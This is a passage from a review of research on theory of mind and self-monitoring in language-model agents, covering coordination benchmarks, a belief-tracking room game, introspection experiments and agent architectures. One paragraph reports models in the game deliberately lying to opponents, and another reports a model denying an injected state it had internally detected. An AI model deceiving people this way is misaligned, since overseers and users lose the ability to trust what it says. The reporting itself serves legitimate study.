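The fourth step is easy to overlook. The robot chose to carry the laundry while Ann was out. If it compares its options only when it finishes a task, it may correctly predict that she is about to search the drawer and still arrive too late.

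Different systems fail at different steps. In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 3 70B predicted its opponent's move with certainty, so its remaining errors must have come from choosing a response. In a long task, an agent may choose well at the start and then fail to notice that its choice no longer makes sense.

### An agent that replans when its partner surprises it

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) concentrate on that last failure in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, works with an unfamiliar partner in a simulated kitchen based on Overcooked. The partner may be chopping, washing or plating, and it can change jobs at any time. A language model chooses the agent's own job, which takes many small steps.

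A separate program, with no language model in it, estimates what the partner is doing. It starts from the jobs the partner has done so far, then applies Bayes' rule to its recent movements:

b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) × Π π(aₗ | ψ)

Here b₀(ψ) is the initial probability that the partner is doing job ψ, and b(ψ) is the updated one. The factor π(aₗ | ψ) is the probability of movement aₗ if the partner is doing that job, and Π denotes the product of these probabilities. The agent has no access to the partner's controller, so it calculates the movement probabilities with its own. This is inverse planning with a self-model, and it carries the usual risk of egocentric projection if the partner does a job differently from the agent.

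Before each update, the agent checks whether its partner's latest behaviour contradicts its best estimate of the partner's current task. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to chopping and 0.2 to plating. The partner then walks towards the plates, which has a probability of 0.05 if it is chopping and 0.7 if it is plating. With a threshold of 0.1, the movement counts as a contradiction because 0.05 is below the threshold. The update then raises the probability of plating to 0.14 / (0.04 + 0.14), or about 0.78.

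The agent needs to check whether its partner's action is surprising before it updates its estimate of what the partner is doing. After the update, its best estimate is that the partner is plating, and it would expect a plating partner to walk towards the plates. An agent that checked only then would find nothing surprising and might continue to plate dishes itself.

A contradiction interrupts the agent only if its earlier estimate was stable and confident, it is in the middle of a job, and it hasn't just replanned. These conditions stop it from changing its plan at every odd movement. If they all hold, the language model receives the updated estimate and chooses a new job.

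Goel and colleagues compared this with ProAgent, which also plans with a language model but doesn't revise its beliefs about the partner in this way. The table gives averages for two kitchen layouts.

| Measure | Open kitchen: ProAgent | Open kitchen: BayesBeliefAgent | Ring kitchen: ProAgent | Ring kitchen: BayesBeliefAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's job identified correctly | 78% | 79% | 71% | 71% |
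| Unsuitable job despite a correct estimate | 41% | 20% | 38% | 28% |
| Suitable job within three steps of a contradiction | 39% | 66% | 43% | 54% |
| Both agents doing the same job | 30% | 15% | 30% | 23% |

The two agents knew their partners' jobs about equally well, so better prediction can't explain why they acted differently. The second row shows the "belief-action gap", which corresponds to the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

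Another comparison tests the two uses of the estimate separately. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,080 points without using the estimate, 1,190 when it was only added to the language model's prompt, 1,405 when it was only used to trigger interruptions, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 400. With one group in the ring kitchen, the agent did best without using the estimate.

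In the same open-kitchen setting, an agent that replanned every ten steps earned a similar score of 1,490, but it replanned 43 times per episode, while BayesBeliefAgent replanned only twice. Replanning less often is useful when each replan requires a call to a large model. With another group of partners, however, regular replanning scored 515 and BayesBeliefAgent only 337, so an agent that replans selectively can miss useful changes.

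In eight of nine settings, BayesBeliefAgent outscored both ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds, an agent that forms verbal guesses about its partner's strategy. But agents trained by reinforcement learning did better in most settings. Noticing that a plan is out of date helps only if the planner can find a better one, and in a third layout, where the cooks depend on each other at every stage, all the language-model agents scored close to zero.

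The contradiction test resembles self-monitoring because it checks one of the agent's own estimates and triggers a change of plan when the estimate fails. A reflective architecture could reuse its monitoring loop for this if it also stored predictions about the partner for the loop to check. BayesBeliefAgent still tracks only the partner's job, not what the partner believes, so it could not tell that Ann was about to search the wrong place until she started walking there.

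### When predicting a partner makes teamwork worse

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking agents to predict each other's actions improves teamwork. Two language-model agents, one playing a robot and the other a human, did 1,000 household tasks in a simulator and could not talk to each other. The researchers independently switched three abilities on and off: seeing what the partner is doing when both are in the same room, exchanging knowledge of where objects are, and predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own.

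Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models tested, including from 38 to 28 per cent of actions for DeepSeek V3.2. Exchanging object knowledge mostly saved time, and shortened Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's episodes by a quarter. But prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points.

| Model | Neither kind of information: no prediction | Neither: with prediction | Both kinds of information: no prediction | Both: with prediction |
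|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

With prediction switched on, the agents mentioned their partner in 55 to 100 per cent of their reasoning steps, far more than before. Someone reading only the reasoning traces might conclude that the agents' theory of mind had improved.

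Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents committed too early to their predictions. If an agent wrongly predicts that its partner will fetch the plates, it may leave the plates alone. The design makes this likely because the agent writes down a single predicted action without a probability, and so skips the second step in the list above. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. The prediction prompt was also longer and described the partner's available actions, which may have affected the results.

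The predictions were often wrong, and lenient scoring made them look better than they were. A partner is usually in the middle of an action when the agent predicts, so an agent that sees its partner walking can say "navigate" and be right about the current action without anticipating anything. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore rescored the predictions, accepting only the action the partner chose next. Accuracy at naming the type of action fell by more than a third on average, and the best result with limited views of the house was 35 per cent. Even when Llama 3.1 70B could see the whole house, it correctly named the type of the next action less than half the time.

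Teamwork therefore improved mainly because the agents reacted to what their partner visibly did. Szlatincsán and colleagues warn against treating better coordination, frequent mentions of a partner, or leniently scored predictions as evidence that an agent attributes mental states. They never asked their agents about beliefs, so their results do not show that the agents lacked this ability either.

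### What would show that an agent uses beliefs

Better evidence would come from episodes where the visible situation is nearly the same but the other person's belief differs. In each row below, the key has moved from the drawer to the shelf, and Ann has just come in to fetch it. The robot's goal is to save her time without interrupting her unnecessarily. The table compares a robot that tracks her belief with three simpler ones.

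| What happened during or after the move | Waits until Ann opens the drawer | Assumes people look where they last put a thing | Assumes anyone at the window knows | Tracks Ann's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann was away | Silent | Tells her | Tells her | Tells her |
| Ann watched through the window | Silent | Tells her | Silent | Silent |
| Ann was at the window, but the blind was down | Silent | Tells her | Silent | Tells her |
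| Ann was away, but Ben phoned her about the move in the robot's hearing | Silent | Tells her | Tells her | Silent |

Each of the simpler robots gets some rows right, and a test with only the first row would count two of them as having theory of mind. Getting all four rows right is much harder to explain without something that tracks what Ann knows. The designer would also need to keep adding situations that the system has not seen in training, since a long enough list of rules could cover any fixed table.

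This is a test of functional theory of mind because it scores the robot on whether it speaks, not on its answer to a question about Ann. The 2026 experiment in which language models tracked others better than themselves is similar, because the models had to choose whether to ask, tell or pass. If the robot fails, its designer can ask it what Ann believes. A wrong answer suggests that it failed to work out her belief, and a right one suggests that it failed to turn a correct prediction into the right action.

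When the robot stores Ann's belief explicitly, the designer can change only that belief and see whether the robot's decision to speak changes. If it doesn't, the robot wasn't using the belief. Doering and colleagues' model of pedestrians did poorly on a test of this kind.

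## Language models that track others better than themselves

In the key test above, a robot has to speak if Ann needs telling and keep quiet otherwise. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tests language models with a game based on the same principle. Unlike the key test, the game includes cases where the player may have missed something. When recent models had to act without writing out their reasoning, they could usually tell that a teammate had missed a change, but they barely beat chance at recognising that they might have missed one themselves.

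### The room game

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. A text describes a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Someone puts an apple in the bag, people leave and come back, and objects move from one container to another. Players in the room know everything that happens. Players outside learn only who enters or leaves, and the rules include a warning that they won't be told about any object that moves while they are out.

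At the end, the players learn which of them will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, A can ask any player what a container holds, tell any player what it holds, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, passing deducts nothing, and nobody has to tell the truth.

Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios and grouped them into four conditions, each of which pairs cases that call for different actions.

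| Condition | Who has to answer | When A should pass | When A should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | A | A saw the object go in and stayed in the room | A left while others stayed: ask B |
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B saw the object go in and stayed in the room | B left and missed a change: tell B |
| True vs False Belief | B | B left, but his belief is still correct | B left, and his belief is now false: tell B |
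| Teammate vs Opponent | A, B or an opponent | An opponent has to answer (a lie also counts as correct) | A or B has to answer, and only the other knows: ask or tell |

A player that always picks the same one of the two plausible actions scores 50 per cent in each condition. The 28 models came from seven providers, and each played every scenario ten times with different objects and containers. Ten people played every scenario once and did well in all four conditions. Some models played with a reasoning trace, some without, and some both ways. Without a trace, a model must choose its action in a single pass through the network and cannot write down who has seen what.

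### When it pays to speak

Let q be the probability that B would answer wrongly without help. If B believes what A tells him, the team can expect these scores:

- A passes: 1 − q
- A tells B: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Telling B is better only if q is above 0.5. In these scenarios q is close to either 0 or 1, because A knows both what the container holds and what B saw. Telling B raises the team's score from 0 to 0.5 if his belief is false, and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if his belief is true. A model that always tells B to be safe therefore loses half a point whenever his belief is true.

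The same calculation applies when A has to answer. Giving up half a point to ask B is worthwhile only if A's information is more likely than not to be out of date. A cannot calculate that probability, because it learns from the text only that it left and others stayed. Ackerman scores asking as correct and passing as wrong, but a player who thinks that objects mostly stay where they are could reasonably pass. A low score on Self Knowledge might therefore reflect a view about how often objects move rather than a failure to notice a gap in one's own knowledge.

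### Scores without a reasoning trace

The table shows the percentage of correct actions for seven of the stronger models, which Ackerman also used in his control experiments. The last row comes from one of those controls, in which the prompt listed what each player knew.

| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
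| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 53.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| Average with knowledge listed | 91.9 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 76.6 |

Five models scored exactly 50 per cent on Self Knowledge, which is what a model gets by choosing to pass every time. Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 failed all four conditions without a reasoning trace, but the table shows that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90 per cent on Teammate Knowledge.

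A model can score highly on Teammate Knowledge without tracking beliefs. In that condition, B is in the room whenever A should pass and outside whenever A should tell him, so a model can get every case right by following the rule "tell a teammate who is outside". In True vs False Belief, B is always outside, and the same rule scores 50 per cent. Most of the models in the table fit this pattern fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent, so if it told B every time his belief was false, it kept quiet in only a fifth of the cases where his belief was true. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.2-chat reliably distinguished true beliefs from false ones in its actions.

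The claim that recent models reach human level at modelling others should be qualified. Without a reasoning trace, most of these models acted correctly on whether B was present, but only one consistently acted on what B believed.

### Listing the knowledge, and asking about it

To check whether the models had failed because they did not understand the rules or could not work out the best action, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, keeping the rules and payoffs the same. The average score on Self Knowledge rose from 53.2 to 91.9 per cent, and six of the seven models got every case right. Those six evidently did not treat asking as a waste of half a point, which weakens the objection about payoffs.

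The list gave the models a lot of help, though. When A had left the room, the list included what the container had held at that time and a note that things can happen while A is out. The models had failed to make almost exactly this inference from the story. The control shows that they can act correctly on a gap in A's knowledge once the prompt points it out. Seven of the weakest models gained little from the list, so choosing the right action also takes some general ability.

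In the other control, Ackerman kept the stories but asked questions instead of requesting an action. Six models were 99.7 per cent accurate at naming the object that B wrongly believed was in the container. They were right 95 per cent of the time about whether B knew the contents for certain, but averaged 61.5 per cent when asked whether they themselves did. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 52.5 per cent on that last question, close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

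This question has no payoffs, so it is the better evidence for a gap between self and other. The answers also show that the weak scores on True vs False Belief and Self Knowledge have different causes. The models reported B's false belief almost perfectly but still told him things he already knew, which is the familiar gap between literal and functional theory of mind. They failed at both reporting their own knowledge and acting on it.

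The models with the least general ability did better than the stronger ones on the question about their own knowledge, averaging 73.8 per cent.

### What a reasoning trace changes

With a reasoning trace, the best models were almost perfect at modelling the other players, and several also matched people on Self Knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, A leaves, and the game announces that A will have to name the contents. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had no trace, but with one it worked out that the players who had stayed could have moved the apple, and it asked B.

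Writing out a reasoning trace does not guarantee that a model will choose correctly. DeepSeek-R1 chose to pass in two very similar scenarios, even though it considered in both that someone might have moved the object. In one, it cited the rule that the text does not tell players who are outside about changes, then concluded that nothing had changed because the text described no changes. Models that called themselves "you" in their traces tended to do worse than those that wrote "I", although very frequent use of "I" was associated with traces in which the model kept insisting that it knew the answer.

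Traces helped models most when they needed to withhold information. Without traces, models tended to share the information with whoever had to answer, even when the answerer already knew it or was an opponent.

Ackerman also tested whether the models were tracking knowledge or just handling a long text. For models without a reasoning trace, adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect, but adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered the models' scores. In one such change, B's belief became false and then true again while he was out. This suggests that the models were updating some representation of B and could handle only a limited number of updates in one pass. Models with a reasoning trace were also sensitive to these changes, except on Self Knowledge, so they may solve that condition in some other way.

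The game rewards some lies. If C is about to answer correctly, A can give up half a point to tell C something false, which may deprive the other team of a full point. Models with a trace did this far more often and were better at leaving alone an opponent who was already wrong. To lie well, a model has to work out what C believes and what C would believe after the lie. The newest models lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of how developers had trained their character.

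### Who "you" are in the game

Ackerman recruited a small group of human players through AI alignment channels on Slack, and he suspects that they paid more attention than most people would. He uses their scores only to show that people can understand and play the game.

All the scenarios also come from a single game, and another game might give different results. The game's wording barely appears in 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text, so memorised phrases probably don't explain the results. The newest models he tested are from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. No one seems to have published results from the game for later models such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may have narrowed.

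A more basic problem is that the game varies two things at once. The text describes any change that B has missed, but when A may have missed one, the model has to think of that possibility without being told of any change. So we can't tell whether the models find it hard to reason about themselves or about events the text doesn't mention. A fairer comparison would have A and B leave together while C stays behind, then ask whether B knows for certain what the box contains. If models fail that question too, they struggle with unmentioned events regardless of who missed them.

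It is also unclear whose knowledge the Self Knowledge condition measures. "You" is a character in a story, and the model has read the whole story. To realise that A may be out of date, the model needs to apply to A the rule it already applies to B, that people who leave a room stop seeing what happens there. It doesn't need to inspect its own processing. In that sense, Self Knowledge tests theory of mind with "you" as the person to understand.

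A robot still needs this ability. Suppose it puts Ann's key on the shelf and goes to the kitchen while Ann stays in the room. An hour later, Ben asks it where the key is. The robot's record contains one clear observation and nothing that contradicts it, so a simple confidence monitor might still output 98 per cent. To recognize that Ann may have moved the key, the robot has to model itself like any other observer who was out of the room.

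### Games that test a model's confidence

Other experiments come closer to measuring self-monitoring itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested 17 models on two games that depended on each model's own ability to answer factual and scientific questions.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate whose record it has seen. To do well, it should keep the questions it is likely to get right. Ackerman tested whether models did this by correlating each model's choices with its earlier results on the same questions, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When he replaced the earlier results with the spread of probability over a model's possible answers, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

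The models therefore had some access to their own uncertainty, but they often relied on poor outward cues instead. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Almost all delegated more when their teammate was stronger, so they took some account of the teammate's ability even in this game.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Models change some answers anyway, so he compared this with a neutral message that the earlier response had got lost:

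lift = (changes when told it was wrong − changes after the neutral message) / (1 − changes after the neutral message)

If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 60 per cent when told it was wrong, its lift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is about the highest any model achieved. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did better than after the neutral message on both sets of questions in a way that none of the simpler strategies tested could explain.

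These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues describe the wider evidence as conflicting. Still, a model can apparently be somewhat aware that it is unsure of a chemistry question but fail to realise that its information about a box is out of date. Its uncertainty about chemistry may show up in the probabilities of its answers, whereas it has to work out who was where to recognise that it should doubt its information about the box.

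### Planted concepts

Researchers have also tried to test whether models can report their own internal states. This is difficult because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing accounts of inner life without examining anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added that pattern to the model's activity while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

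Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when it was injected at the right strength and location. In the published example, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the inner state, does not rely on reading earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of the state as a state. His evidence for the last criterion is indirect, and he stresses that the models usually failed.

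Later work traces how the detection happens. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which mainly studied the open model Gemma 3 27B, found components that produce "no" by default and others that suppress them when something unusual enters the network. The paper also reports that this ability appears only after the main training on text. The version of Gemma not trained for chat claimed to notice an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise separates a "gate", which affects whether a model reports an intervention, from a "router", which affects where the model reports it.

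A model can also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of detection inside a Qwen model that denied noticing anything. After the model read a document arguing that such introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

For theory of mind, reporting what a state contains matters more than detecting that it is there. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect that a concept has been injected without identifying it, and then guess a common one such as "apple". Like a confidence score, such a detector can't represent what Ann believes.

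### Access that an outsider lacks

Some apparent self-knowledge doesn't require access to a model's own processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the "privileged access hypothesis", which is that a model can learn things about its own processing that nobody could reliably infer from its behaviour. It also cites evidence against the hypothesis. In one experiment, models predicted the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models' output.

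*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to control. Lindsey had found that a model told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence does represent aquariums internally, but anyone who reads the instruction knows what the model is supposed to represent. Aoki and colleagues withheld that information. Four open models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score. They were not told that the score came from a measurement of their internal activity, such as how positive it was. Any effects were small and inconsistent. The measured positivity often rose over the turns, but it also rose when the score was random.

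A report can draw on a model's inner workings without being about the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The choices followed preferences that were never stated in training. The model soon chose well, but it could describe the preferences accurately only much later in training. The correlation between its descriptions and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83, while its choices improved only from 0.82 to 0.92. Among separate models trained on one character each, those that described the preferences accurately used more similar parts of the network for choosing and for describing.

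Atkinson and colleagues call this self-report, because the preferences exist only in what the model has learned. But they asked the model what Gregor Samsa would prefer, which could equally be a question about someone else's mind. In a language model, "self" may mean the network, the assistant it plays in a chat, or a character in a prompt. The injection experiments suggest that these differ in practice. Gemma detected injections best when it played the assistant, and it started reporting injections that hadn't happened when the researchers recast the exchange as a story about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob.

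### Beliefs inside the network

If models can report B's false belief almost perfectly, they must represent that belief separately from the actual contents of the box. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for these separate representations in Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards. They gave it short stories, each followed by a statement such as "the pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained simple classifiers on the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The classifiers had to predict whether the statement was true in the story and whether the main character believed it.

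Zhu and colleagues could tell from the activity of many attention heads whether the statement was true. Most heads showed nothing about what the character believed, but a group in the middle layers indicated it with over 80 per cent accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers shifted the heads' activity in the direction that represented "the character believes this, but it is false". The model's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on false-belief questions and fell from 95 to 85 per cent on true-belief questions.

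The "self" in their title is an all-knowing reader, whose beliefs are simply the facts of the story. This representation cannot help with Self Knowledge, where A has to recognise that it is not all-knowing. It might even be part of the problem, if a model gives "you" the reader's view by default. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the reader's view is more stable than representations of other people's beliefs, which change with the wording of the prompt even where the wording should not matter. It also reports that representations of others' beliefs become more reliable in larger models.

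Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out more of the procedure in larger models. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each person, object and drink a tag that records whether it came first or second, and stores the tags for Bob and the bottle at the word "beer". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their tags to look back to that word and retrieve the drink. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another tag that links Bob and Carla, and uses it to add what Carla did to what Bob knows.

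To check this, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from one story into another. When they copied only the tag that points to the answer, the model switched its answer from "coffee" to "beer", the drink in the tagged position, even though "beer" was not the correct answer to either story. This is hard to explain unless the model was following a pointer.

### A mechanism that also handles photographs

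These mechanisms may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with two other kinds of outdated record. One was a photograph of a food truck taken before the truck moved. The other was a Python variable. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

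Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of individual attention heads between pairs of prompts to see what each head contributed. In Qwen2.5 14B, one group of heads in the middle layers signalled whether the record still matched the world, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the old or the new answer. Much the same middle-layer heads were involved whether the record was a belief, a photograph or code. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

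The "outdated" signal also transferred between beliefs, photographs and code. Adding the signal from photographs to a question about a belief moved the model's answer slightly more than adding the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, at 23 to 68 per cent. The study covers two older models and simple stories, and it does not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

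In people, by contrast, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The model's shortcut is sensible for Ann's key, because her belief is like a photograph of the room taken when she left.

It also suggests why models do badly on Self Knowledge, although nobody seems to have tested this. The middle-layer heads respond when a record no longer matches a change that the text describes. When A leaves the room and the text describes nothing further, A's last view of the box still matches everything the model has read, so the heads don't respond and the model treats A as up to date.

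### Whether self-monitoring has to come first

Designers of reflective architectures usually start with an agent that monitors itself and leave modeling other minds for later. This order suits an agent that stores its beliefs explicitly. It also fits Goldman's account of how people understand minds, though the evidence from humans is unsettled.

Several language models can report another player's false belief almost perfectly, even though they have weak access to their own confidence and detect planted concepts unreliably. An agent therefore does not need good self-monitoring to represent someone else's belief, at least in simple stories. A plausible reason is that the models' training text is full of characters who are mistaken about something, and following such text requires keeping track of who knows what. Very little of the training text requires a model to judge its own state.

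The evidence doesn't show that tracking others and tracking oneself are independent abilities. Ackerman found that Self Knowledge scores without a reasoning trace did not correlate with scores in any other condition. But no model did notably better than chance on Self Knowledge, so the differences between those scores may have little to do with how well each model tracks its own knowledge. With a reasoning trace, scores across the conditions were more strongly correlated.

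Children show a similar gap. Ackerman cites research in which they recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after age five, at least a year after they usually pass false-belief tests. Children may well monitor how sure they feel from early on, but they learn later that their own view of the world is limited, and this understanding draws on the same ideas as understanding other people.

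If a robot runs on a language model, its self-model needs testing as much as its model of Ann. The robot should record in memory when it last saw the key and who has been in the room since, just as it records what Ann saw before she left.

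## Designs that add theory of mind to an agent

A robot that has a record of what Ann saw must also turn that record into a prediction and use the prediction when it chooses what to do. Researchers have tried to build both abilities into cognitive architectures and into programs that organise hypotheses generated by a language model. They have also tried training agents until they learn to anticipate others.

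### Other agents inside a cognitive architecture

PsychSim, a social simulation system that Stacy Marsella and David Pynadath introduced in the mid-2000s, gives every agent beliefs, goals and a planner. An agent's beliefs include models of the other agents. These models have much the same format as the agent itself and can contain further models. In one scenario, a school bully decides whether to pick on another child by working out how the teacher and the onlookers would react. The planner runs these models whenever it evaluates an option, so changing a model can directly change the agent's choice. The designer must specify the goals each agent might have and how deeply the models nest.

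In 2014, Pynadath, Marsella and Paul Rosenbloom used a simple negotiation game to try four degrees of opponent modelling in Sigma, Rosenbloom's cognitive architecture. One agent had no model of its opponent, another learned how often the opponent took each action, a third knew which goals the opponent might have, and the last had to infer the opponent's goals from its behaviour. All four used the same learning mechanism, which suggests that an architecture can support a richer model of others without a new learning mechanism.

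Laura Hiatt, Anthony Harrison and Greg Trafton used ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists built to simulate human memory and reasoning, for a robot that works with people. When a teammate does something unexpected, the robot runs several versions of its model of that person, each with different knowledge or a different choice among reasonable actions, and looks for the one that best explains what happened. If Ann unexpectedly went to the shelf, such a robot could run one version in which she saw the move and another in which she did not. In their 2011 experiment, people rated this robot as a more natural and intelligent teammate than one that said nothing or one that only pointed out the unexpected action, but the ratings don't measure how often its explanations were right.

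All of these systems have a working version of the component that Lewis and Sarkadi only name in their first tier. These systems' weakness is that someone has to write the possible goals and beliefs in advance.

### Guesses that have to predict something

A language model can supply these possibilities itself. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a game-playing agent that asks a language model to describe each other player's strategy in words, such as "plays rock every time". It keeps a separate list of guesses for each player. The language model uses the latest guess and up to five of the best earlier ones to predict that player's next move. A correct prediction earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and the program then updates the value V of the guess:

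V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which take it to 0.76. One wrong prediction drops it to 0.23, and three more correct ones bring it back above 0.7. A guess with a value of 1 falls to 0.4 after a single error. If no guess has reached 0.7, the agent uses its most recent one. The language model turns the chosen guess into a plan, and further steps turn the plan into moves.

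Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games, and it beat other language-model agents in most of them. In a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors, its rewards were near zero or negative while it was gathering information, and consistently high once a guess had passed the threshold.

They also removed parts of the system in this game. Scoring the guesses improved results, but keeping any earlier guesses helped most. An agent that keeps only its latest guess loses a good explanation as soon as the language model writes a worse one. GPT-4 only sometimes found the right strategy by reasoning alone. The tests used five episodes per scenario and models that are now old, and the prompts had to include the rules of each game.

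The guesses describe strategies, not beliefs, so "Ann goes to wherever she last left her things" could score well for months and then fail on the first day she watches the robot through the window. Still, its value would drop sharply at once, and the agent would detect that its model of her had stopped working.

### Checks that never reach the other person

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate inverse planning, which normally requires a designer to specify the other agent's mind. A language model reads a story, extracts the events, proposes a small set of mental variables such as a goal and a belief, suggests values for them, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. It scores the resulting model M on a question q:

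U(M, q) = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and zero when one answer is certain. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α sets how much each one lowers the score. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable or includes an earlier moment of the story.

In one AutoToM example, a florist called Kavya starts a bouquet with roses that a monkey has damaged without her knowledge. AutoToM's first model leaves out what she does with the roses, and gives a 50 per cent chance that she believes they are fresh. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal to the model, so her use of the roses counts as evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

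With GPT-4o as the language model, AutoToM raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 63.4 to 80.9 per cent. Hand-specified models reached 82.7 per cent, so choosing the variables automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell when the researchers restricted AutoToM to the last moment of each story. It also fell when they made AutoToM use every moment, because irrelevant events can interfere with its inferences. Many questions in Hi-ToM, one of the five benchmarks, can be answered with a shortcut.

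However, the score rises with a model's confidence, even when the model is wrong. If the first model of Ann contains only her goal and the key's real location, it might give a 99 per cent chance that she will go to the shelf, for an entropy of 0.056. A better model, which includes what she saw, might give a 90 per cent chance that she will go to the drawer, for an entropy of 0.325. The wrong model scores higher even before AutoToM subtracts the penalty for extra variables. It also clears the threshold immediately, so AutoToM would never try the better one. In such a familiar story, a language model would probably include Ann's belief, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues list missing variables among the system's remaining errors. And because this version of AutoToM answers questions without acting on the answers, it gets no feedback from what Kavya or Ann does next.

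Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MetaMind*, explicitly join theory of mind to metacognitive checking, in a system for conversation. It gives language models three roles:

- The Theory-of-Mind Agent suggests several things the user may believe, want, intend or feel. If someone remarks that work has been exhausting lately, it might suggest burnout or a wish for sympathy.
- The Moral Agent revises these suggestions in the light of cultural, ethical and professional norms, and selects one.
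- The Response Agent writes a reply, scores it for empathy and coherence, and can write another if the score is too low.

A "social memory" carries the user's preferences and emotional patterns from one exchange to the next. The system raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMBench from 74.8 to 81.0 per cent. Accuracy rose most on questions about what people know, from 52.1 to 68.2 per cent, and did not improve on questions about intentions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that all three roles were necessary in their ablations.

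The selection rule doesn't simply pick the most likely suggestion. For each suggestion h, the Moral Agent calculates:

λ × P(h | context) + (1 − λ) × log[P(h | context) / P(h)]

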